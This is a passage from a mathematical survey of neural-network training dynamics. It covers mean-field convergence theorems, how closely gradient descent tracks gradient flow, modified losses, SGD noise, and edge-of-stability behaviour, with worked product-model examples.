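The limit is then a global minimiser of F. For finite networks whose starting distributions approach the required one, the loss tends to the same minimum as width and training time go to infinity, in either order.

*Gradient descent on infinitely wide neural networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2022) gives a short proof for sufficiently smooth neurons. Suppose the flow converges to a distribution that isn't a global minimiser. ∇Ψ is zero at every neuron in this limit, so Ψ is zero there too, because homogeneity gives w · ∇Ψ(w) = 2Ψ(w). Since the limit isn't optimal, Ψ must be negative in some other direction.

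Now take the set of directions in which the limiting Ψ, on the unit sphere, is below some level −c. The regularity condition lets us choose c so that Ψ has a nonzero slope along the boundary of this set. Late in training, Ψ_t is close to its limit, so neurons at the boundary turn inwards and none leave. Homogeneity also fixes how their lengths change:

d‖w‖²/dt = −2w · ∇Ψ_t(w) = −4Ψ_t(w).

If Ψ_t is at most −c/2 throughout the set, the squared length of every neuron in it grows at least as fast as e^(2ct). The flow deforms the initial distribution continuously, so a distribution that starts with neurons in every direction still has some in this set. Their average squared length would go to infinity, which contradicts convergence.

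The spread condition fails when every neuron lies on the line u = −v. No neurons then lie in the directions where −2uv is negative, so none grow. The condition is stronger than necessary for the product model, since a single neuron off that line is enough to reach slope 2.

Training a finite network can also fail, although a modest width is often enough. Bach and Chizat generated data from a network of four ReLU neurons with two-dimensional inputs and trained other networks to reproduce it. A network of five neurons could represent the target exactly, but training did not always find that solution. With 100 neurons, all the trained neurons converged to the directions of the original four. In a second test, with 100-dimensional inputs and ten original neurons, the success rate over 30 runs rose quickly once the width exceeded ten.

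Without homogeneity, training can converge to a high loss, as it did in an experiment by Mei and colleagues. The task was to distinguish two Gaussian distributions in 320 dimensions with the same mean but different variances. Their neurons had no trainable output weights, and the activation dipped from −2.5 to −4 and then rose to 7.5. With 800 neurons, training converged to a low loss from one scale of Gaussian initial weights and to a high loss from another. The continuity equation predicted both outcomes, so a wider network would not have avoided the high loss. They prove that if the activation only increases and further technical conditions hold, training on this task reaches nearly the lowest possible loss when the dimension is large and the width is at least proportional to it.

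The convergence assumption is harder to check. Chizat and Bach could not rule out flows that never converge, though they do not expect them when the distribution stays in a bounded region. The assumption fails for cross-entropy if the network can classify all the training data correctly, because the loss then has no minimiser and the outputs keep growing. The theorem also gives no bound on the training time or the width needed.

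The kink in the ReLU prevents the gradient flow from being well defined in this setting, so Chizat and Bach replace each incoming weight θ by θ|θ| and fix the sign of each neuron's output. This gives the same class of functions with a differentiable parametrisation, but training follows a different path. For bounded activations such as the sigmoid, they use a second theorem that requires homogeneity only in the output weight. Under this theorem, the output weights can all start at zero if the incoming weights cover the whole parameter space.

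### Beyond homogeneous neurons

Common activations such as GELU and SiLU are neither homogeneous nor bounded. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends the result to these activations and to a single layer of attention heads, where the heads play the role of neurons.

They keep the linear dependence on the output weights c, which can now be a vector. This is enough to give

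d‖c‖²/dt = −2Ψ_t(w).

A neuron's output weights grow while Ψ_t stays negative along its path. Petit and colleagues define an escape region as a set of starting parameters from which Ψ_t stays below a fixed negative number as long as the distribution remains close to the candidate limit. If every distribution that isn't a global minimiser has such a region, and the neurons initially cover the whole parameter space, the flow can converge only to a global minimiser.

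These regions are difficult to find. GELU and SiLU behave like ReLU for large inputs, so one construction uses neurons with large parameters, where homogeneity holds approximately. It assumes that the training inputs have a probability density, which rules out finite datasets. Another construction follows neurons close to a stable minimum of Ψ and allows finite datasets, but it requires a nondegeneracy condition that is hard to verify in advance. A third handles bounded activations with a single output. It also corrects the proof of a proposition in Chizat and Bach's paper by adding an assumption about how the gradients behave for very large parameters.

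Petit and colleagues also prove that the flow exists for Gaussian initial weights, which the 2018 theorem excludes because they are unbounded. Their global-convergence results still assume convergence in Wasserstein distance.

Mei and colleagues do without the homogeneity assumption by adding random noise and weight decay to each gradient step. The noise adds a diffusion term to the continuity equation, so neurons spread into regions that the ordinary flow might never reach. Under smoothness conditions, the distribution converges to the unique minimiser of a modified objective, which adds the weight penalty and a term favouring spread-out distributions. The time this takes doesn't depend on the width, but their proof suggests that it can grow exponentially with the number of parameters per neuron.

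### Finite width and finite steps

Mei and colleagues also bound the distance between the continuity equation and ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Each step uses one new example, the network has p neurons with D parameters each, and the step size is η. With probability at least 1 − e^(−z²), the expected loss on new data differs from the prediction of the continuity equation by at most

C e^(CT) √max(1/p, η) · [√(D + log(p/η)) + z]

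at every step up to time T. The constant C doesn't depend on p, η, D or T.

Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the width and dividing the step size by four halves this bound. The width needs to be large compared with the number of parameters per neuron, but not compared with the number of training examples. Reaching time T takes T/η steps, so once the network is wide enough, adding neurons doesn't increase the number of examples needed.

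The exponential factor limits the bound to short training times. Mei and colleagues don't expect to remove it in general, because the assumptions allow unstable flows in which small differences grow exponentially. The theorem also assumes bounded labels and bounded contributions from each neuron, which excludes unrestricted output weights. Petit and colleagues cite later work that avoids the exponential growth and gives bounds for polynomially long training when the answer depends on only one direction of the input.

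### The kernel that moves with the neurons

The output of the network still follows the tangent-kernel equation. After the change of speed by p, the kernel is an average over the distribution:

K_t(x, x′) = ∫ ∇φ(x; w) · ∇φ(x′; w) dμ_t(w), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to w.

Unlike in the fixed-kernel regime, the neurons move by order one, and the kernel adapts to the data. The current distribution of neurons determines how the distribution evolves, but the current function is generally not enough to determine how the function evolves, because different distributions can give the same function and different kernels.

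A changing kernel can still give a convergence rate if it never develops null directions on the training data. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2022), in *A Functional-Space Mean-Field Theory of Partially-Trained Three-Layer Neural Networks*, prove such a result for networks with two hidden layers. They draw the first-layer weights at random and keep them fixed, train the middle weights, and optionally train the output weights.

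Each neuron in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. This sum is a function h(x) of the network's input. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the network as a distribution over pairs (a, h), where a is an output weight. The part of the kernel that comes from training the middle weights is

Q_t(x, x′) G(x, x′), with Q_t(x, x′) = ∫ a² σ′(h(x)) σ′(h(x′)) dμ_t(a, h).

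G is the kernel of the untrained first layer, so it stays fixed. Its matrix on the training inputs is positive definite if the first layer has Gaussian weights and a suitable activation, such as ReLU, and no two training inputs lie on the same line through the origin. Multiplying this matrix entry by entry with the matrix of Q_t gives a positive definite matrix as long as the diagonal entries of Q_t stay above zero. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on these entries that holds throughout training. The bound requires some output weights to start above a certain size and the second activation to have a slope bounded away from zero on some interval.

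Under squared loss, this gives

L(t) ≤ L(0) e^(−κλt),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of G's matrix and κ > 0 depends on the initial weights, the activation and the data. Unlike Chizat and Bach's theorem, the result doesn't assume convergence, and it gives a rate. However, the proof relies on the frozen first layer, because a trained first layer would change G. The rate can also be very slow, since λ may be tiny for large datasets.

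In an experiment with 18 training points in two dimensions, the training losses of these networks fell exponentially. A version scaled for the fixed-kernel regime also fitted the training points but predicted the test points poorly.

### Deep residual networks and transformers

With several trained hidden layers, a neuron's effect depends on the neurons in other layers, so the network is no longer a simple average over neurons. Residual networks are easier to analyze because each layer adds only a small change to the hidden state, the list of numbers passed from layer to layer. If each layer's contribution is divided by the number of layers, the hidden state follows a differential equation in the limit of infinitely many layers. The hidden state's velocity at each depth is an average over a distribution of neurons.

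*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) shows that such a network trains as if it were infinitely wide, whatever its actual width, once it is deep enough. Since each layer changes the hidden state only slightly, the random differences between neurons average out across layers as well as within them. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the difference between the network's output and that of the limit is of order

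1/depth + √(hidden-state size/(depth × width)).

Even one neuron per layer is enough if the depth is much larger than the size of the hidden state.

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, let the size of the hidden state go to infinity too. Earlier descriptions of this limit involved correlations across the whole history of training, which made it hard to see that training was still descending a loss. They prove that the limit is ordinary gradient descent on a continuous-depth network with Gaussian initial weights. For inputs with d coordinates and outputs with k, the limiting hidden state needs only d + k coordinates. Their error bound has the two terms above and a third that depends on the data. For finite-dimensional data, this third term shrinks like one over the square root of the hidden-state size.

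An earlier version of the first part of the proof required the hidden state to be no larger than about the width of a layer. Given a single prompt, the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the complete argument that removes this condition. The theorem covers a fixed number of training steps, so it identifies the path of training but doesn't show that the path reaches a global minimum.

In *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) prove convergence for transformers under more restrictive conditions. They place a distribution of attention heads at every depth and use a version of the Wasserstein distance that lets heads move only within their own layer. They also treat the tokens as a distribution, so their results don't depend on the number of tokens. The model consists of attention layers, with the key matrix fixed to the identity and an extra bias added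 to the query. Fixing the key matrix doesn't reduce what an attention layer can compute, but it changes the training dynamics.

Barboni and colleagues prove that the gradient flow exists and is unique. If the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the value matrices is positive at the start and the initial loss is small enough, the loss tends to zero exponentially. To check the kernel condition, they map each token distribution to a function of a vector q, log E[e^(q · y)], where y is a token drawn from that distribution. The attention kernel has no null directions exactly when no nontrivial linear combination of these functions is affine (linear plus a constant). Token sets drawn independently from a probability density meet this condition with probability one. The small initial loss is much harder to achieve, because training has to start close to a solution.

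## How closely small steps follow the flow

Most convergence results for wide networks concern gradient flow, but computers train in finite steps. A guarantee for the flow carries over to gradient descent only if the steps stay close to the flow's path. Keeping the parameters close is enough to keep the outputs close. If the output gradient has length at most J on the line segment between two parameter settings, the outputs at those settings differ by at most J times the distance between the settings.

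### The error of one step and of many

Gradient descent is Euler's method for the flow, so each step follows the tangent to the flow's path at the point where the step begins. Write g for the gradient of the loss and H for its matrix of second derivatives. The flow has velocity −g, which changes at the rate Hg, so after time η the flow reaches

θ(η) = θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg + …

A gradient descent step moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, which differs from the flow's position after time η by about (η²/2)Hg. At (1, 1) in the product model, H is the identity and g = (−1, −1). A step of 0.1 takes both parameters to 1.1, while the flow takes them to 1.0942. Halving the step to 0.05 reduces the error in each parameter from 0.0058 to 0.0013, roughly a quarter of its previous size.

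To bound the error of a whole run, suppose that the eigenvalues of H never exceed β in size and that the gradient is never longer than γ. One step then adds an error of at most βγη²/2. The error already present can also grow, because a gradient step can push two nearby points apart, by a factor of at most 1 + ηβ. If e_k is the distance between gradient descent after k steps and the flow at time kη, then

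e_{k+1} ≤ (1 + ηβ)e_k + βγη²/2.

Adding up the T/η steps of a run of length T gives

e ≤ (ηγ/2)(e^(βT) − 1).

For a fixed T, the error bound is proportional to η, so gradient descent converges to the flow as η goes to 0. But the bound grows exponentially with T, so it is nearly useless for long runs. With β = 4 and γ = 1, a step size of 0.001 guarantees an error below 0.03 at T = 1. To guarantee an error of 0.01 at T = 10, the step size would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹.

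### Curvature along the path

The bound is so pessimistic because it is derived as if all curvature drove neighbouring paths apart. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, a step multiplies a small separation between paths by 1 − ηλ. Positive curvature therefore pulls the paths together, as long as η is below 2/λ, and only negative curvature drives them apart.

Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a theorem about training by applying a classical result from numerical analysis. Let −m(t) be a lower bound on the eigenvalues of H within distance ε of the flow's position at time t, and let β and γ hold within distance ε of the whole path. If both methods start at the same point, gradient descent stays within ε of the flow up to time T whenever

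ηβγ ∫₀ᵗ exp(∫ₛᵗ m(r) dr) ds < ε for every t up to T.

The left side bounds the error at time t. When m is constant, it simplifies as follows:

| Smallest eigenvalue of H near the path | Bound on the error at time T |
|---|---|
| at least μ > 0 | ηβγ/μ |
| at least 0 | ηβγT |
| at least −m, with m > 0 | ηβγ(e^(mT) − 1)/m |

For a strongly convex loss, a single step size keeps gradient descent close to the flow for all time, while for a loss that is only convex, the error grows at most linearly with time. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) proves a slightly sharper linear bound for its convex loss, βηT/2, for step sizes up to 1/β. The gradient of that loss has length at most 1, and a gradient step never moves two points further apart, so the total error is at most the sum of the one-step errors.

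The exponential in the last row is sometimes unavoidable. Elkabetz and Cohen construct a loss whose flow first crosses a region with curvature −a in one direction and −a/2 in another. There gradient descent departs from the flow's path by an amount proportional to η. The flow then enters a region with curvature −a in both directions, where the gap grows like e^(at). To end up near the flow's position at time T, gradient descent needs a step size of order e^(−aT).

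In a neural network with three or more layers, enlarging some layers and shrinking others can make the smallest eigenvalue of H arbitrarily negative without changing the function. But gradient flow from small initial weights keeps the layers at similar sizes, because it conserves the differences between them. For such paths in linear networks, Elkabetz and Cohen bound the negative curvature by a multiple of the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the overall matrix, plus a small term due to the initial weights. This gradient vanishes as the network approaches a global minimum, so most of the negative curvature vanishes too. They derive a similar bound for ReLU networks, but only within regions of parameter space where no neuron crosses its kink.

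In the product model with u = v and slope a, the eigenvalues of H are 3a − 2 and 2 − a. As the slope grows from 0.01 to 2, the first eigenvalue is negative only until the slope reaches 2/3. The integral of m over that stretch is about 1.70, so a small early error can grow by a factor of at most e^1.70, or about 5.5, however long training lasts. Using the most negative eigenvalue, −1.97, for an entire run of length 10 would give a factor of 3.6 × 10⁸.

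For deep linear networks with one output, Elkabetz and Cohen use this mechanism to prove that gradient descent itself reaches a global minimum. They assume squared loss, inputs rescaled so that their second-moment matrix is the identity, and small balanced initial layers. If the initial weights are random and there are at least two inputs, the theorem applies with probability one. But the number of steps grows exponentially with depth, and the theorem requires tiny steps, at most about 2 × 10⁻²¹ for three layers.

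Their experiments suggest that much larger steps are safe. They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks to classify handwritten digits, using a step size of 0.001 and then steps 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller. At equal training times, the losses were nearly the same, and the distance between the parameters was small compared with the distance they had travelled. This is good evidence that gradient descent stays close to the flow at a step size of 0.001, but that is a cautious choice when training on the full dataset. Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, reports that networks follow the flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η, which is 2,000 for η = 0.001, and leave it afterwards.

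### The loss that finite steps descend

Instead of bounding the error, we can ask which differential equation gradient descent follows more accurately. Numerical analysts call this backward error analysis. It adds a correction to the flow,

dθ/dt = −g + ηf₁(θ),

and chooses f₁ so that the solution agrees with a gradient descent step up to order η². After time η the corrected flow is at

θ − ηg + η²f₁ + (η²/2)Hg + terms of order η³.

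This matches θ − ηg if f₁ = −Hg/2. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, so the correction is itself a gradient, and the corrected equation is gradient flow on the modified loss

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The error of one step is now of order η³ instead of η². Over a fixed training time, the total error is of order η² instead of η, although the constant can still grow exponentially with time.

For the loss (w − 2)²/2, the modified loss is (1 + η/2) times the original, so the corrected flow is slightly faster. With η = 0.1 and a start at w = 0, the corrected flow reaches w = 1.300 at t = 1, which is much closer to gradient descent's 1.303 than the original flow's 1.264 is.

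Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, applied this calculation to deep learning. They interpreted the extra term as a hidden penalty on steep regions of the loss, and predicted that larger steps would lead to flatter minima and better test accuracy. To test this, they trained five-layer networks with 50 to 1,600 neurons per layer on handwritten digits, using step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. At their highest test accuracy, networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients. They were also more accurate on test data and tolerated more random noise in their parameters. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same relation between step size, gradients and accuracy, and explicitly adding the penalty to its loss raised test accuracy by more than 12%.

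These results fit the prediction, but they don't show that the hidden penalty is the cause. Changing the step size also changes other aspects of training, and the results with an explicit penalty show that penalising gradients can help but not how much the hidden penalty contributes. Barrett and Dherin also found smaller values of their penalty in larger networks, but they define it as the average squared derivative per parameter. The modified loss contains the sum of the squared derivatives, with a coefficient of η/4 whatever the size of the network.

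Measuring the hidden penalty directly requires comparing a full-batch step with gradient flow over the same elapsed time. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that comparing the step with −η∇L instead gives a difference of exactly zero. Computing the flow with many small Euler steps would reintroduce an error of the same form as the one being measured.

The modified loss is also accurate only under certain conditions. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) notes that its derivation assumes the gradient is analytic near the current parameters, which fails at the kinks of ReLU networks. Adding corrections can improve the match, and *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) states that keeping n of them leaves a one-step error of order ηⁿ⁺². However, the full series generally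 diverges. Barrett and Dherin cite a theorem that guarantees a good approximation only below a certain step size, which they could not calculate for real networks. Below that step size, the penalty doesn't help gradient descent escape local minima, because every local minimum of a non-negative loss is also a local minimum of the modified loss.

A quadratic loss λw²/2 shows what goes wrong with larger steps. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, and a flow that matches this factor must decay at the rate

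−ln(1 − ηλ)/η = λ + ηλ²/2 + η²λ³/3 + …

The modified loss supplies the first two terms. If ηλ exceeds 1, the series diverges and w changes sign at every step, which no flow of this kind on a line can do. If ηλ exceeds 2, gradient descent diverges, but gradient flow on the modified loss still converges. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, note that these modified equations do not extend to training that oscillates. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives small-step corrections for Adam and RMSProp.

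### Drift across the family of flows

In the product model, gradient flow conserves c = u² − v², and each value of c gives a different flow of the slope. Finite steps do not conserve it. With r = uv − 2, one step takes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. Squaring and subtracting, the terms in η cancel, which leaves

c_new = (1 − η²r²)c.

This is exact for every step size. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) derives it separately for each neuron of the wide product model.

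The modified loss predicts the same decay to leading order. Here it equals (r²/2)(1 + (η/2)(u² + v²)), and its flow is

du/dt = −rv(1 + (η/2)(u² + v²)) − (η/2)r²u,

with u and v exchanged for dv/dt. The first term conserves c, just as the original flow does. The second shrinks both parameters and gives dc/dt = −ηr²c. Over one step of length η, this multiplies c by e^(−η²r²), which is 1 − η²r² up to terms of order η⁴.

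Over a whole run, c therefore shrinks by a factor of about exp(−η∫r² dt). From (2, 0.5), the integral along the original flow is 0.109, which gives the estimates below:

| Step size | Estimated final c | Actual final c | Final (u, v) | Sharpness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient flow | 3.750 | 3.750 | (2.149, 0.931) | 5.48 |
| 0.01 | 3.746 | 3.746 | (2.148, 0.931) | 5.48 |
| 0.1 | 3.709 | 3.696 | (2.138, 0.935) | 5.45 |
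| 0.3 | 3.630 | 3.346 | (2.069, 0.967) | 5.22 |

All four runs end at slope 2, but at different points on the curve uv = 2. Gradient descent thus drifts between flows with different values of c, while exact gradient flow keeps c constant. A single large step can change c substantially. For example, one step of size 0.5 from (0, 1), where r = −2, lands on (1, 1) and takes c from −1 to 0.

Beneventano and Woodworth prove that, for small enough steps, the final imbalance is smaller than the initial one but not zero. They also find a trade-off between reducing c and converging quickly. The slope moves at a speed proportional to √(c² + 4a²), so reducing c slows convergence, which gives c more time to shrink. They conclude that gradient flow can be a misleading approximation of gradient descent, especially with moderate or large steps.

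Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, describe the drift in a way that also applies to other networks. At each step, they measure the sharpness at the point where gradient flow would end if it started from the current parameters. In the product model this sharpness is √(c² + 16), which falls whenever |c| does. They prove that it never rises for products of several scalar weights, for a large set of starting points and step sizes. In experiments it also fell steadily in fully connected networks, VGG11 and ResNet20.

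For the two-layer linear network Z = UVᵀ, one step changes the conserved matrix UᵀU − VᵀV by

η²(VᵀGᵀGV − UᵀGGᵀU),

where G is the gradient with respect to Z. The change is again of order η² per step, so it adds up to order η over a fixed training time. Where different parameters on the same level of loss compute different functions, such a drift can change the learned function as well.

### What minibatches add

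Stochastic gradient descent replaces g with the gradient on a random batch, g + ξ. If the batch is a fair sample, the noise ξ averages to zero, so the average step from any given point is still −ηg. If ξ has covariance matrix Σ, one step adds noise with covariance η²Σ, and T/η steps with independent batches add about ηTΣ. The typical displacement from noise is therefore proportional to √η. For noise of standard deviation 1 and T = 1, it is about 0.1 when η = 0.01 and 0.01 when η = 0.0001.

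The usual continuous description keeps this noise as a random force. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) gives it as the stochastic differential equation

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √η Σ(θ)^(1/2) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. A common rule for choosing step sizes comes from this equation. Making the batch four times larger divides Σ by four, so multiplying η by four restores the original equation. But *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns that a rule derived from the equation alone can be wrong. For the optimizer RMSProp, a proposed rule leaves the equation unchanged but alters the starting value of one of its variables, and so alters the process.

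In *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, Perko (2025) explains that the approximation holds for averages over many runs, such as the expected loss at a fixed time, and not for the path of any single run. For these averages, gradient flow already has an error of order η, and adding the noise term does not improve the order. An error of order η² requires both the noise term and the correction −(η/2)H∇L, which is the same correction that backward error analysis gives for full-batch steps. For linear regression, Perko finds that the noise term usually reduces the error, although this depends on the batch size and on how heavy-tailed the inputs are. *Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (2026) proves an error of order η² when the unknown is an element of a Hilbert space, such as a function, but it compares stochastic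 gradient descent with a discretised version of the equation.

Backward error analysis can also treat each batch separately. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) shows that a single step on a batch approximately follows the gradient flow of that batch's loss plus η/4 times the squared norm of that loss's gradient. Averaging this penalty over batches does not give the average path. With independent batches, the correction in Perko's equation contains only the full gradient.

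The product model with noisy labels shows both effects. Suppose that y is 1 or 3 with equal probability and each step uses one fresh label. Each step multiplies c by 1 − η²(uv − y)², which averages 1 − η²(r² + 1) over the label. The noise term of the stochastic equation accounts for the 1, and the correction accounts for r². Once the slope reaches 2, c would stop shrinking if the labels were exact, but with noisy labels it keeps shrinking, roughly as e^(−ηt). At η = 0.01, c shrinks by about 1% by t = 1 and by 63% by t = 100. Gradient flow is therefore a good approximation over a fixed time but not over times of order 1/η.

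The stochastic equation becomes less accurate as the step size grows. For the loss kw²/2 with gradient noise of variance σ², it predicts that the long-run variance of w is ησ²/(2k). The actual variance is ησ²/(k(2 − ηk)), which is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηk/2), or 1.05 at ηk = 0.1, 2 at ηk = 1 and 10 at ηk = 1.8. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) uses the same loss to argue that the continuous description fails for step sizes between 1/k and 2/k, even though training remains stable there.

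The standard theorems require small steps, a fixed time horizon, sufficiently smooth losses and independent batches. Training usually violates the last condition, because developers pass through the whole dataset before reusing any example, which makes later batches depend on earlier ones. Perko proposes replacing Brownian motion with a random path that repeats in every epoch, up to a reshuffling of its increments. For strongly convex losses and suitably decreasing step sizes, he proves that the resulting equation converges, but a rigorous bound on its distance from actual training is still missing.

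## Step sizes too large for gradient flow to describe

Gradient flow and the corrections from backward error analysis both describe training with small steps. With larger steps, gradient descent can oscillate across a valley of the loss while drifting slowly along it. Neural networks spend much of their training in this state at ordinary step sizes. The models in this section follow the average path and treat the oscillation separately, because no smooth curve passes through the oscillating parameters.

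### The threshold 2/η

On the quadratic loss Sx²/2, where S is the curvature, each gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. The parameter approaches the minimum if this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, which for positive S means S < 2/η. With η = 0.4, the threshold is 5. At S = 4, each step multiplies x by −0.6, so x changes sign but shrinks. At S = 5, the factor is −1 and x alternates between two values. At S = 6, the factor is −1.4 and the oscillation grows without limit.

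With several parameters, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of H, the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The largest eigenvalue of H is the sharpness, and gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. A neural network's loss is only approximately quadratic near any given point, so we can use the threshold to predict when small oscillations start to grow, but not what happens once they are large.

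### The edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured the sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. One network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.01, its sharpness rose to the threshold of 200. The parameters then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

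They call the initial rise "progressive sharpening" and the subsequent state the "edge of stability". They found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activations, under both squared loss and cross-entropy. It also appeared in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, in deep linear networks, and in standard ResNet and VGG networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at a different threshold, which for the common "heavy ball" version is (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the momentum parameter.

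Avoiding the edge of stability can greatly increase the number of training steps. When Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow numerically for a VGG network with batch normalisation, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable at that sharpness, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and therefore at least 16,622 steps to finish training, whereas it took 329 steps with η = 0.16.

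In another experiment, they trained a network with η = 2/200 until it settled at the edge of stability, then reduced η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new threshold of 300. So there were still sharper regions for the network to enter, and the larger steps had kept it out of them. The transformer and the deep linear network did not follow gradient flow closely even before they reached the threshold.

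### Why the oscillation doesn't run away

Self-stabilization, the explanation that Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, proposed, depends on the third derivative of the loss. Suppose the parameters are at w + xq, where q is the top eigenvector of H at w, with length 1, and x is the displacement along it. Expanding the gradient around w gives

∇L(w + xq) = ∇L(w) + xSq + (x²/2)∇S + …

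The second term produces the oscillation, as in the quadratic case. The third term contains the third derivative of the loss, taken twice in the direction q. This equals the gradient of the sharpness S = qᵀHq, because q maximises qᵀHq among unit vectors and so a small rotation of q doesn't change it to first order.

A gradient descent step subtracts η times all three terms. The second term changes sign whenever x does, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The third depends on x², so every step pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness, whichever side of the valley they are on.

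Let y = S − 2/η be the excess sharpness. In the simplest case, x and y follow

x_new = −(1 + ηy)x,

y_new = y + η(α − βx²/2),

where α = −∇L · ∇S measures how fast gradient flow would raise the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖². When x is small, y rises at the rate α. Once y is positive, x grows exponentially. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, but x keeps growing until y is negative. Then x shrinks and the cycle starts again. In the limit of small steps, the size of x and the value of y follow the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. These equations have a conserved quantity, so the cycle neither grows nor dies out in this approximation.

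Meanwhile, the parameters can still move in other directions. Damian and colleagues conclude that training approximately follows projected gradient descent, which takes ordinary steps but returns to the region with sharpness at most 2/η whenever a step would leave it. They prove that their predictions for the loss, the sharpness and the parameters are accurate to within small errors for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps. The theorem assumes that gradient flow would keep raising the sharpness, that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, and that the higher derivatives are well behaved. It doesn't explain the first assumption, known as progressive sharpening, or show that training converges.

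### The product model above its threshold

The product model with η = 0.4 has a threshold of 5. Start from (u, v) = (2.2, 0.6), where the slope is 1.32 and the sharpness is 4.93. Gradient flow conserves c = u² − v² = 4.48 and would end on the curve uv = 2, where the sharpness is √(c² + 16), or about 6.0. Gradient descent cannot settle there. It does the following instead:

| Step | (u, v) | Slope uv | Loss | u² − v² | Sharpness where the flow would end |
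|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.200, 0.600) | 1.320 | 0.231 | 4.480 | 6.01 |
| 1 | (2.363, 1.198) | 2.832 | 0.346 | 4.149 | 5.76 |
| 2 | (1.964, 0.412) | 0.809 | 0.709 | 3.689 | 5.44 |
| 3 | (2.161, 1.348) | 2.912 | 0.416 | 2.852 | 4.91 |
| 4 | (1.669, 0.560) | 0.934 | 0.568 | 2.473 | 4.70 |
| 5 | (1.908, 1.271) | 2.425 | 0.090 | 2.023 | 4.48 |
| 6 | (1.691, 0.947) | 1.601 | 0.079 | 1.965 | 4.46 |
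| limit | (1.772, 1.128) | 2 | 0 | 1.87 | 4.41 |

The slope overshoots 2, and the loss triples in two steps. But each step also multiplies c by 1 − η²(uv − 2)², so larger swings reduce c faster. After three steps, the value in the last column falls below 5. Gradient flow from there would lead to a minimum where gradient descent is stable, and the swings soon die out.

The final sharpness of 4.41 is well below the threshold of 5, whereas neural networks tend to stay close to the threshold. In a network, gradient flow keeps increasing the sharpness while the loss can still fall. In the product model, gradient flow conserves c, so nothing restores the sharpness of the end point once the swings have reduced it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often end with such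 a gap. They construct a simple function whose final sharpness is just below 2/η, and prove this for starting points in a large local region.

### The central flow

Following every oscillation is difficult, especially when several eigenvalues have reached the threshold and the motion becomes chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average the oscillation out. If x averages to zero and x² averages to σ², the expansion of the gradient suggests the equation

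dw/dt = −∇L(w) − (σ²/2)∇S(w).

Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation is gradient flow. At the threshold, the sharpness should stay constant as long as gradient flow would raise it. By the chain rule, dS/dt = −∇S · ∇L − (σ²/2)‖∇S‖², and setting this to zero gives

σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖².

This is 2α/β, the value of x² at which the self-stabilization cycle balances. Substituting it into the first equation removes the component of ∇L along ∇S. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. At the boundary of this region, the central flow moves along the boundary unless gradient flow points back inside. The loss never rises along this path, but it falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. The step size sets both the region's boundary and the amount of training time each step covers.

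When several eigenvalues reach the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ², and the penalty becomes half the gradient of the Σ-weighted sum of the entries of H. Three conditions determine Σ: no eigenvalue of H may rise above 2/η, the oscillation may involve only eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at the threshold, and Σ must have no negative eigenvalues. Finding Σ means solving a small optimisation problem at every moment.

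The central flow also predicts how much the oscillation adds to the loss. A displacement x along a direction of curvature 2/η adds x²/η, so the average loss during training should be L(w) + σ²/η, where L(w) falls steadily and σ²/η is due to the oscillation.

### How well the central flow tracks training

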